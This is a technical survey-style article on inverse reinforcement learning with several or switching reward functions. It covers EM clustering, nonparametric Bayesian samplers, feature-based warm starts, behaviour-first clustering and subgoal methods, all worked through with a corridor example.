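# Inverse reinforcement learning with several or switching reward functions

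## From one reward to several

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the goals of an agent (a person, animal or machine) from its behavior. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, so that an agent trying to maximize the long-run sum of these numbers would behave roughly as the demonstrator did.

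Engineers use these methods when nobody can specify the reward by hand. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Neuroscientists use the same methods to infer a mouse's goals.

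Most early methods infer a single reward function from all the data. The methods described here allow several, either because different demonstrations had different purposes or because the agent changed its purpose partway through a demonstration.

### States, rewards and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after that action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

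The running example is an animal that lives in a corridor of seven cells, with a nest in cell 1 at the left end and water in cell 7 at the right end. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value, starting from state $s$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

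Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a drink ten steps off is worth about 0.35 of a drink now. The value of a single action adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

A perfect maximiser would take the action with the highest $Q$ every time. Real demonstrators hesitate and make mistakes, and a model that gave those mistakes probability zero would collapse at the first one. The common remedy is the Boltzmann policy:

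$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Better actions are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. At zero the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\beta$ as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Other papers use its inverse, the temperature. Papers also differ in how they compute $Q$. Some use the value of the best policy and treat the Boltzmann formula as noise in the agent's choices. Others add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which makes the Boltzmann policy exactly optimal.

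Only the gaps between action values matter. If the animal steps right nine times out of ten and $\beta = 1$, then $Q$ for right exceeds $Q$ for left by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

### Working back from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes: extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. With a Boltzmann policy this becomes a statistical task. Each candidate reward $r$ implies a policy $\pi_r$, and the policy gives a probability to every action in the record. The log-likelihood of a demonstration $\tau$ is the sum of their logarithms:

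$$\log L(r;\tau) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The best reward brings this sum closest to zero. The transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on the reward. Suppose the animal takes six steps right, from nest to water. A policy that steps right with probability 0.9 scores $6 \ln 0.9 = -0.63$, and one that steps right with probability 0.1 scores $-13.8$.

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the procedure with one path across a 5 × 5 grid that contains puddles. The path is one of many shortest routes to the goal, and it misses the puddles. The reward that makes this path most likely is high at the goal and lower on puddles than on dry ground, and under it the path has probability 0.17. The maximum likelihood reward therefore implies that the demonstrator avoided the puddles on purpose, although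 someone who only wanted to reach the goal quickly could have taken the same path.

That inference could be wrong, and more data would not always correct it. Michini and How (2012) point out in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all behaviour is optimal under a reward function that gives every state the same number. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of rewards fits the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that this holds even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

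Adding up the log-probabilities of separate steps also requires assuming that the agent is trying to maximise one reward and that its policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what happened earlier. Ramachandran and Amir state both assumptions explicitly.

### Where a single reward fails

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who may be trying to reach the shop safely one day and rushing to a meeting the next. If someone labels each trip with its purpose, the task splits into two ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problems, but the trips are usually unlabeled. A single reward fitted to all the trips together has to compromise between caution and hurry, and may not describe the driver's goals on either day.

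Two records can look different, though, even when the same reward explains both. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, imagine two shoppers who enter a mall wanting to reach the same electronics shop. One walks straight there, and the other keeps turning into side corridors before coming back on course. They have the same preferences and differ only in temperature. A method that assumes one temperature for everybody can mistake the second shopper for someone with different preferences.

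Tasks that end where they began cause a different problem for single-reward methods. Michini and How simulated an agent on a 20 × 20 grid that made five loops, each time visiting three locations in turn and returning to its starting cell. They fitted three single-reward methods and counted how often the learned policy disagreed with the demonstrator's recorded actions. None of the three settled on a good policy. All three had done so on an earlier task with one true reward, so the loop was probably the cause. Michini and How's own method, which splits a demonstration into subgoals, recovered all four locations, but the data suited it because they had generated the demonstrations from subgoals.

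A loop is awkward to explain with a single reward. In a deterministic world where the reward depends only on the state and the agent can stay put, an agent at the loop's highest-reward state earns at least as much by staying there as by going round again. So the loop can be optimal only if every state on it has the same reward, which is again the uninformative constant.

Rewards on state–action pairs are more flexible, because each move of the circuit can have its own reward. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, object that describing a simple habit this way takes many redundant rewards. The approach also fails once the agent passes through the same state in two directions. They argue that an agent with a fixed goal has no reason to act differently on a second visit, so a different action means either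 a mistake or a change of goal.

Suppose the animal in the corridor walks from the nest to the water and back in twelve steps. It passes through cells 2 to 6 twice, once in each direction. A stationary policy has one set of probabilities per cell, so its best fit in those five cells is 0.5 for each direction. Even if it predicts the two end cells perfectly, its log-likelihood is at most $10 \ln 0.5 = -6.93$.

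We can keep a single reward by enlarging the state. If the state also records whether the animal has drunk since it left the nest, the corridor has fourteen states instead of seven. One reward then explains the whole trip, because it can favour the water before the animal has drunk and the nest afterwards. Two rewards over the original states and one reward over the enlarged states can therefore describe exactly the same behaviour.

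The choice between them is often practical, because the researcher has to know what to add to the state, and the state space grows fast. In a maze with 127 positions, keeping track of just two positions at a time takes 16,129 states (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*).

### Two components in the corridor

Suppose instead that the animal has two components, each a reward function with the policy that follows from it. The "water" component steps right with probability 0.9 in every cell, and the "nest" component steps right with probability 0.1. Using the same probabilities in every cell is a simplification. If the only reward were the water itself, discounting would shrink the difference in value between stepping right and stepping left as the animal got further away, and its steps would become less certain. At any moment one component determines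 the animal's steps, but the observer sees only the steps and not the label that records which component is active.

Real data of this kind come from an experiment in which ten mice with restricted access to water explored the 127-position maze in darkness for seven hours. One end point supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had little reason to wait there. Sheng and colleagues describe the mice as alternating between seeking water and returning home, and their method also finds a third mode, exploration. The true labels for the mice are unknown, so an artificial corridor is useful for checking what a method should find.

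### Where the hidden label sits

Methods with several rewards differ most basically in where they put the label.

**One label per demonstration.** The animal sets out either for water or for the nest and keeps to that aim until the record ends. If component $k$ has share $\rho_k$ of the demonstrations, the probability of the observed actions is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \prod_t \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

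This is the model of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, and it fits the driver with two kinds of day. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a version that does not fix the number of components $K$ in advance. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) also gives each demonstration one label, but it first groups demonstrations with similar movements and only then learns a reward for each group, separating "what happened" from "why it happened".

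**One label per step, without memory.** Here the animal draws a component afresh at every step, and the sum moves inside the product:

$$\prod_t \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Michini and How label each step with a subgoal, though each subgoal's share depends on how many other steps it already accounts for. A demonstration can now contain several goals, so their method can handle the loop. It ignores the order of the steps when assigning labels.

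**One label per step, with memory.** The label at each step depends on what came before, through a switching rule. In the simplest case the rule is a table of probabilities $P(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$ for moving from one label $z$ to the next, and the likelihood adds up every possible sequence of labels:

$$\sum_{z_1,\ldots,z_T} P(z_1)\,\pi_{z_1}(a_1 \mid s_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

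*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses such a table. Sheng and colleagues replace it with a small recurrent neural network that takes the history so far as input, because a table that looks back only one step cannot represent a goal that fades as fatigue or satiation builds up.

The placement makes a large difference even when the two components are known exactly. The table below gives log-likelihoods in the corridor. Both components are equally likely at the start, and the model with memory has a 0.1 chance of switching before each later step.

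| Placement of the label | Six steps, nest to water | Twelve steps, to water and back |
|---|---|---|
| One per demonstration | −1.33 | −14.45 |
| One per step, without memory | −4.16 | −8.32 |
| One per step, with memory | −1.82 | −5.05 |

On the one-way walk, the label per demonstration does best, since the label with memory gives some probability to switches that never happen. On the return trip, the label per demonstration does very badly because half the steps go the wrong way for whichever component it assigns. The memoryless label does no better than a coin toss on either walk, because an even mixture of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5. Only the label with memory beats the ceiling of −6.93 for a single stationary policy on the return trip.

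Memory also affects how a method treats a stray step. If an animal walks three steps right, one left and three more right, then without memory, and with equal shares, the nest component's responsibility for the left step (the inferred probability that it produced the step) is 0.90. With the switching rule above, it falls to 0.12, because a slip is more likely than two changes of goal in quick succession. Šošić and colleagues criticize memoryless labels in general because they cannot reliably separate noise from a real change of goal. With memory, however, a step where the animal really did turn back would also look like a slip.

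All of these models return $K$ components when $K$ is specified, even if the data come from an animal with one goal and unsteady habits. We therefore need to test whether the components match the true structure, using data where that structure is known, and prove that they do where possible. Whether the components are subagents, meaning parts of the animal that are usefully described as pursuing their own goals, is a separate question. A good fit from two components cannot answer it alone, because the fourteen-state animal makes the same trip to the water and back with a single reward.

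## Grouping whole demonstrations by their reward

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had surveillance in mind when they worked out how to fit a model with one label per demonstration. In a railway station, for example, people who intend to travel buy tickets and go to their trains, while people meeting a passenger wait where others can see them.

The model would be easy to fit if we knew either the labels or the rewards. Knowing the labels, as in the example of the driver, would leave only ordinary single-reward problems, while knowing the rewards would let us work out which one best accounts for each demonstration. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing parts, to estimate both. It starts from random rewards and alternates between estimating the labels and refitting the rewards.

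### Expectation-maximisation

The E step holds the rewards fixed and computes each component's responsibility for each demonstration. For component $k$ and demonstration $i$, this is the component's share $\rho_k$ times the probability of the observed actions under its policy, divided by the total of these products over all components:

$$u_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_t \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j \prod_t \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

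The M step holds the responsibilities fixed and updates everything else. With $N$ demonstrations, a component's new share is its average responsibility, and its new reward is the one that maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{ik} \qquad\qquad r_k = \arg\max_r \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{ik} \log L(r;\tau_i)$$

The formula for $r_k$ is the ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem with weights added. A demonstration with responsibility 0.9 counts as nine tenths of a demonstration. The problem splits up this way because EM maximises the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations and their labels together, which is a sum of separate terms:

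$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} u_{ik} \log \rho_k + \sum_{i}\sum_{k} u_{ik} \log L(r_k;\tau_i)$$

No term contains both a share and a reward, or two different rewards, so the M step consists of $K$ separate single-reward problems that existing methods can solve. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues describe each reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a cell contains a puddle, and adjust the weights by gradient ascent.

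Suppose the animal in the corridor steps right, right and left. The probability of these steps is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ under the water component and $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ under the nest component. If the two components have equal shares, the water component's responsibility is $0.081/0.090 = 0.9$.

To illustrate the M step, we can describe each component by a single number, its probability of stepping right, instead of searching over rewards. Suppose one recorded walk has five steps right and one left, and another has five left and one right. We start from a poor guess of 0.6 for one component and 0.4 for the other. The 0.6 component then has responsibility 0.84 for the mostly rightward walk and 0.16 for the other walk. Its new probability of stepping right is the weighted fraction of right steps, which is 0.72. Two more rounds raise it to 0.82 and then 0.83.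 This nearly matches the five-in-six frequency of right steps in the mostly rightward walk, because the component now has nearly all the responsibility for that walk and almost none for the other.

The model also poorly fits a walk of three steps right and then three left, as it did the longer return trip. The walk has probability $0.9^3 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0007$ under both components, so each gets a responsibility of 0.5. Choosing each step by a coin toss would make the walk about 21 times more probable. Refitting the components or adding more can only partly improve the fit, because every component still has a stationary policy and an animal that starts at the nest leaves cells 2 and 3 once in each direction.

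### Puddles and reckless drivers

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on their puddle grid with 12 demonstrations from two imagined demonstrators. Five paths came from one who always avoided the puddles on the way to the goal, and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers set $K$ to 5, to leave some slack, and ran EM for ten iterations. After one iteration, EM had assigned the clear-cut paths to the right demonstrator. It gave the puddle-avoider a responsibility of 0.3 for an ambiguous path that came from the other demonstrator, which is reasonable because someone who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them by chance.

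The five components contained only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. The researchers matched the components to the demonstrators by hand. This is easy with a dozen paths and two policies, but it would be much harder if the copies differed slightly from one another.

Their driving test used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road strip on each side. A person drove in four styles:

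- "Safe" avoided both collisions and the off-road strips.
- "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road.
- "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road.
- "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road.

The learner then received a new demonstration in the student style and had to drive well by the student's standards, using an average of the inferred rewards. It did better with EM than when it learned from the new demonstration alone or fitted one reward to all the data.

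Vroman's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports exact figures for a rerun with three 60-step demonstrations per style and $K = 5$. The expected value difference measures how much worse the learned policy does than the demonstrator's under the true reward. Fitting one reward to all the data gave a difference of 1.45. EM with maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning in the M step reduced it to 0.32.

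Clustering did not help with every method. Vroman put seven learning methods inside EM, and four of them did worse than the single pooled reward, with differences of 1.50 to 1.78. Only the two methods that maximise likelihood did much better than pooling, with differences of 0.32 and 0.44. This is probably because the E step evaluates rewards by likelihood, so an M step that optimises a different objective conflicts with it.

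Later researchers used the same approach to sort students into types by their behaviour. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that this application needed a discrete description of the student's situation, with 17 features, and that the method does not extend to large continuous state spaces. The M step also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem in a known environment. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues partly avoided this in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (2020), with a method that clusters demonstrations and infers rewards from a fixed batch of data, without interacting with the environment. They applied it to data from a social network.

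### Poor solutions and a better starting point

An exact EM iteration never lowers the likelihood, but EM can get stuck. In the example with two walks, suppose both components start with a 0.5 probability of stepping right. Every responsibility is then 0.5, and refitting gives both components 0.5 again, so EM never leaves this point. The log-likelihood stays at −8.32, although separating the components would raise it to −6.79.

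Random starting values avoid this exact tie, but Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that EM still has many local optima with nearly the same likelihood and very different rewards. They therefore cluster the demonstrations before learning any rewards. Their method sums the discounted features along each demonstration into one vector $\phi(\tau)$, then groups the vectors with an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means. Each group provides the starting share and starting reward for one component, and EM then starts from these values.

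This works because their main model, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, makes the probability of a whole demonstration grow with the exponential of its total reward, $\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is the demonstration's feature vector and $\theta$ holds the reward weights. Demonstrations whose feature vectors point in a similar direction are therefore likely under similar weights. A group's average feature vector can serve as a first guess at its reward weights, though the method can also fit a maximum likelihood reward to each group.

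The groups need to be far enough apart for this to work. Roughly, the separation condition says that most of the demonstrations a component can produce are typical of it. For any two typical demonstrations $\tau$ and $\tau_a$ of a component, and any demonstration $\tau_b$ that the component could not have produced,

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\big(\phi(\tau_a)-\phi(\tau_b)\big) \ge d$$

for some margin $d > 0$. The typical demonstrations must also lie close together compared with the margin. If at most a fraction $\delta$ of each initial group is misplaced or atypical, Snoswell and colleagues prove that the next E step changes the responsibilities for a demonstration by a total of no more than

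$$\epsilon = 2\delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{B+K-1}$$

on average, when the starting weights are the group averages. The quantity $B$ grows exponentially with the margin, so for well-separated groups only the clustering errors remain.

If the initial clustering is mostly right, this guarantee means that EM starts close to a point where it would settle, though the rewards could still be wrong. In the corridor, suppose the only feature is the number of right steps minus left steps. A straight six-step walk then scores 6 if it goes to water and −6 if it goes to the nest. A walk out and back scores 0, halfway between them.

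Snoswell and colleagues tested the warm start on ElementWorld, a grid that an agent crosses through lanes of different elements, such as water, dirt and grass. Each of the three components has a reward function that favors one element. The agent loses 1 point for a step on that element and 10 for a step on either of the others. The table gives averages over 100 random grids, with 100 demonstrations each. Held-out log-likelihood measures how well the model predicts 100 further demonstrations, and grouping error is 0 for perfect groups. Reward error is the average expected value difference between the inferred and true rewards, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible.

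| Starting point | Held-out log-likelihood | Grouping error | Reward error | EM iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 | 17.2 |
| Clustered features, fitted rewards | −19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 | 3.4 |
| True labels supplied | −19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 | none |

The warm start did about as well as having the true labels. Compared with a random start, it improved the log-likelihood by only 2 percent but cut the reward error by 45 percent. Running EM several times and keeping the run with the highest likelihood may therefore still produce inaccurate reward estimates.

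The benefit was smaller on real data. Snoswell and colleagues also analysed taxi journeys in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments, using three components. Starting from fitted rewards cut the average training time from 198 minutes to 68, but the final likelihood was about the same and the inferred rewards were largely similar. Starting from average feature vectors did not save time, which the researchers attribute to a substantial violation of the separation condition. Nobody knows the taxi drivers' true rewards, so this experiment can't show whether any of the solutions were right.

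### Letting the data set the number of components

EM needs a value for $K$ before it starts. According to *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), the usual choice when the number of rewards is unknown is a Dirichlet process mixture, which has no upper limit on the number of components. It assigns demonstrations using the Chinese restaurant process, in which each demonstration tends to join a large group but sometimes starts a new one, like customers choosing tables as they arrive at a restaurant.

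Suppose that all demonstrations except number $m$ already have labels, and that $n_k$ of them belong to component $k$. Before we look at its actions, the probabilities for demonstration $m$ are

$$P(\text{component } k) = \frac{n_k}{N-1+\alpha} \qquad\qquad P(\text{new component}) = \frac{\alpha}{N-1+\alpha}$$

The concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how readily new components appear. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule from a mixture with $K$ components. They give the shares a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter $\alpha/K$ and average over all shares. The probability of joining component $k$ is $(n_k + \alpha/K)/(N-1+\alpha)$. As $K$ goes to infinity, $\alpha/K$ goes to zero, so the probabilities of joining the occupied components add up to $(N-1)/(N-1+\alpha)$. The remainder, $\alpha/(N-1+\alpha)$,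 is the probability of starting a new component.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, and six of nine earlier walks belong to the water component and three to the nest component. The prior probabilities for a tenth walk are then 0.6 for water, 0.3 for the nest and 0.1 for a new component. Suppose also that the tenth walk is right, right, left, and that the new component would step in either direction with equal probability. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods and normalizing gives posterior probabilities of 0.76 for water, 0.04 for the nest and 0.20 for the new component.

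For the walk of three steps right and three left, the new component gets a probability of 0.70. It fits better than the other two, but it describes an animal that wanders at random, not one that goes somewhere and comes back. Even with $K$ left open, the method still assumes that each demonstration has only one reward.

The number of components depends on the rule as well as the data. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number is about 2.9 among ten demonstrations and 5.2 among a hundred, before we look at any actions. Whether the data then move the number towards the true one has to be tested by experiment.

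### Choi and Kim's sampler

Choi and Kim combined this rule with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards and updates it using the demonstrations. The updated distribution has no simple formula, so they sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. This algorithm proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them so that, in the long run, it visits each possible answer in proportion to its probability.

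Each round first goes through the demonstrations. For each one, the sampler proposes a component according to the Chinese restaurant process and draws a reward from the prior if the component is new. It accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(\tau \mid r_{\text{proposed}})}{P(\tau \mid r_{\text{current}})}\right\}$$

If the walk right, right, left currently belongs to the nest component, the sampler always accepts a proposed move to the water component, because the likelihood is nine times higher there. It accepts the reverse move one time in nine. These occasional moves to a lower likelihood let it escape some of the poor solutions where EM would stay.

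The sampler then adjusts each component's reward by taking a step in the direction that raises the reward's posterior probability, adding random noise, and again accepting or rejecting the result. This update needs only one such step, whereas EM solves a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for every component in every round. In a timing test on a small grid, the sampler converged much faster than EM.

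Choi and Kim compared the two methods on an 8 × 8 grid with three randomly generated reward functions. With few demonstrations, neither did much better than fitting a separate reward to each demonstration. With more data, both improved, and the sampler had significantly lower errors than EM, even when EM started with the correct $K$.

They also simulated three driving styles on a highway, with three demonstrations of each. Two of the drivers went fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, while the third drove slowly and liked to hit other cars. The sampler's average expected value difference was about 0.35. Fitting each demonstration separately, with no clustering, gave 0.52, EM with $K = 6$ gave 0.89, and EM with the correct $K = 3$ gave 4.53. The last error is so large because EM often merged different drivers, ending up with 2.2 groups on average. With $K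 = 6$, the spare components gave it more chances to keep the drivers apart.

The hardest test used the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players with different habits supplied three demonstrations each: an expert who collected coins and killed enemies, a coin collector who avoided killing, an enemy killer who avoided coins, and a player who ran for the finish and avoided both. EM failed to group the demonstrations by player, even with 100 restarts. Choi and Kim's sampler made one clear mistake, putting one of the coin collector's games with the expert's.

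The sampler also split the enemy killer's three games into two components, which Choi and Kim do not count as an error. Both components had a weight of 1.00 for killing enemies, but the weight for collecting coins was −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. The sampler therefore treated a stronger and a weaker dislike of coins as separate reward functions. This isn't obviously wrong, because the same person may have minded coins less in one game.

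### Rewards from neural networks

The methods of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues and of Choi and Kim represent each reward as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. This fails when the reward depends on combinations of features. Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. All components share the main part of the network, which turns the description of a state into more useful features. Each component has its own small output layer that turns those features into a reward. The method adds an output layer when the Chinese restaurant process opens a new component, and deletes a component when it loses its last demonstration.

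Because the components share most of the network, a new one does not have to learn everything from its own few demonstrations. Sharing also makes a full Bayesian treatment impractical, since the sampler would have to explore all the network's parameters. Bighashdel and colleagues instead use two variants of EM that draw one label at random for each demonstration and then update the network. The first computes the responsibilities of all existing components and one possible new component before drawing the label. The second proposes a label and accepts or rejects it, as Choi and Kim's sampler does. The first variant takes longer per round but needs fewer rounds and is faster overall.

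One of their test worlds is a 32 × 32 grid in which every cell has one of two colours. The reward depends on how many cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block have a particular colour. One component, for example, gives 5 points if exactly four cells have that colour, −10 if exactly five do, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of the individual colours cannot express such a rule. With three reward functions, both variants had much lower expected value differences than EM with linear rewards and Choi and Kim's method. The rewards they learned kept this advantage on newly generated grids.

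The results here also depended on $\alpha$, with values between 0.5 and 1 working best. Lower values gave fewer components and higher values gave more, and both made the learned policies worse. These methods therefore replace the choice of $K$ with a less direct one that still affects the answer.

### Grouping by behaviour before learning rewards

All of these methods let the inferred rewards determine the final groups. Mone and colleagues call this approach "reward-first" and argue for grouping the demonstrations first instead. They mainly criticise deep learning methods in which a single hidden code both identifies the group and controls the reward. The number of possible codes is fixed, so a wrong choice of $K$ affects everything else, and new kinds of behaviour require full retraining. When such a method does badly, it is hard to tell whether the grouping or the reward learning failed.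 Researchers also have to run the learned policies to find out what the groups mean, because the method doesn't show how the original demonstrations relate to one another.

Not all of this applies to the methods described above, since Choi and Kim's sampler doesn't need $K$. Mone and colleagues object to it because Bayesian methods take a lot of computation in continuous spaces, such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

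CoMI-IRL works in three stages. It first trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to summarise each demonstration as a vector. This training uses no rewards. It is contrastive, so the network learns to give similar vectors to matching items and different vectors to the rest. To create a match without labels, the method passes the same demonstration through the network twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. It also matches short segments with the demonstrations they come from.

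The method then links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours in the vector space. If the network splits into disconnected pieces, each piece becomes a group. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for densely connected communities to use as groups. This process determines the number of groups, although the number depends on settings that the method chooses by checking which groupings remain stable. Finally, an ordinary single-reward method learns each group's reward independently.

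LiMIIRL also clusters demonstrations first, but EM can then regroup them based on the learned rewards. CoMI-IRL has no such correction, so a grouping error carries over into the rewards. Mone and colleagues saw this happen on a simulated two-legged walker when they tried simpler versions without the trained encoder. The raw demonstrations overlapped, so the groups were poor, and some of the learned policies collapsed. But because the stages are separate, a researcher can inspect the groups before reward learning starts.

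A more basic difficulty is that similar behaviour does not always mean similar goals, or vice versa. Suppose the corridor also has food in cell 4. One animal walks right from the nest to the food, and another walks left from the water to the food. A single reward at cell 4 explains both walks, but they have no step in common. The animal from the nest moves exactly like one that has begun a walk to the water, so grouping by movement would tend to put those two together even though their goals differ.

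One goal can split into several groups, as in Mone and colleagues' experiment with a two-jointed robot arm. CoMI-IRL found two groups for each of the arm's six possible targets, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The researchers regard this as a discovery, since it lets a user choose the elbow position. But someone who wants to know the arm's goals would count twice as many as there are, because the true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target.

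The split also affected the learned rewards. Mone and colleagues measured their distance from the true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores certain differences that don't affect the best policy. The average distance was 0.71 for CoMI-IRL's individual rewards and 0.62 for a reward-first method with the correct $K$. Combining the two rewards for each target by taking the higher value reduced the distance to 0.54, the best result. But combining them requires knowing which groups share a target, and the clustering alone doesn't show this.

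In *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) study the opposite problem, in which different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. In tests on four simulated robotics tasks and an artificial driving task, they found that their clustering method had its greatest advantage over existing ones when the demonstrations were hard to separate.

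Learning rewards and groups together can still fail when demonstrators with different rewards take similar paths. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's model on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects. With demonstrators who preferred either red or blue, the model grouped all 20 demonstrations correctly. Adding a third type that preferred black lowered the grouping score to 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The grid contained no blue objects, so the demonstrators who liked blue and disliked red only avoided red, and their paths overlapped with those of the demonstrators who liked black. On a different grid with all three colours, the score was 0.48 because the paths still overlapped.

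A reward-first method can separate similar movements only if the rewards imply different action probabilities in at least some of the states the animal visits. Otherwise, the recorded steps are equally likely under each reward, and grouping the demonstrations first can't tell the rewards apart either.

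## Splitting a demonstration into subgoals

When an animal walks to the water and back, both goals appear in one recording, so methods that group whole demonstrations can't separate them. Michini and How give each step its own label, where a step is a state–action pair such as "right, from cell 3". They compensate for the extra labels by keeping the rewards very simple. Each component is a subgoal, defined by a positive reward $c$ at a single state $g$ and zero reward everywhere else.

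$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } s = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At each step, the agent chooses a subgoal and follows the Boltzmann policy for reaching it, as if no other state had any value. A complicated demonstration can then result from several simple rewards instead of one elaborate reward.

### Sampling the labels and the subgoals

Michini and How estimate the labels and subgoals by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. The labels follow the Chinese restaurant process, applied to steps instead of demonstrations.

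To redraw the label $z_i$ of step $i$, the sampler compares the existing subgoals with a new one, $g_{\text{new}}$, drawn at random from the candidates:

$$P(z_i = j) \propto \frac{n_j}{N-1+\alpha}\,\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_j) \qquad\qquad P(z_i = \text{new}) \propto \frac{\alpha}{N-1+\alpha}\,\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_{\text{new}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, $n_j$ is the number of other steps that have subgoal $j$, and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. A subgoal is likely to be chosen if many other steps already have it and it makes this action probable.

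Suppose the animal has walked from the nest to the water and back. The current labels assign the six rightward steps to the water and the six leftward steps to the nest, and $\alpha = 1$. To redraw the label of the rightward step from cell 3, the sampler sets that step aside, which leaves five steps for the water and six for the nest. If the new subgoal happens to be cell 5, the weights are $\frac{5}{12} \times 0.9 = 0.375$ for the water, $\frac{6}{12} \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for the nest and $\frac{1}{12} \times 0.9 = 0.075$ for cell 5. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15.

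The sampler also redraws the location of each subgoal, given the steps that currently belong to it:

$$P(g_j = g) \propto P(g) \prod_{i:\, z_i = j} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Michini and How print a sum here instead of a product, apparently by mistake. They derive the formula from a joint probability that multiplies the likelihoods of the steps, and the corresponding formula by Šošić and colleagues has a product. If a component has six steps right, the product makes the water $9^6 = 531{,}441$ times as likely as the nest to be its subgoal. With a sum, the ratio would be 9 to 1 however many steps the animal took, so more evidence would not make the answer more certain.

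### Why the candidates are visited states

Only states where the demonstrator took an action are candidate subgoals. The corridor has at most seven candidates, so the method can solve seven planning problems before sampling and then look up the results, instead of solving a new problem every time the reward changes.

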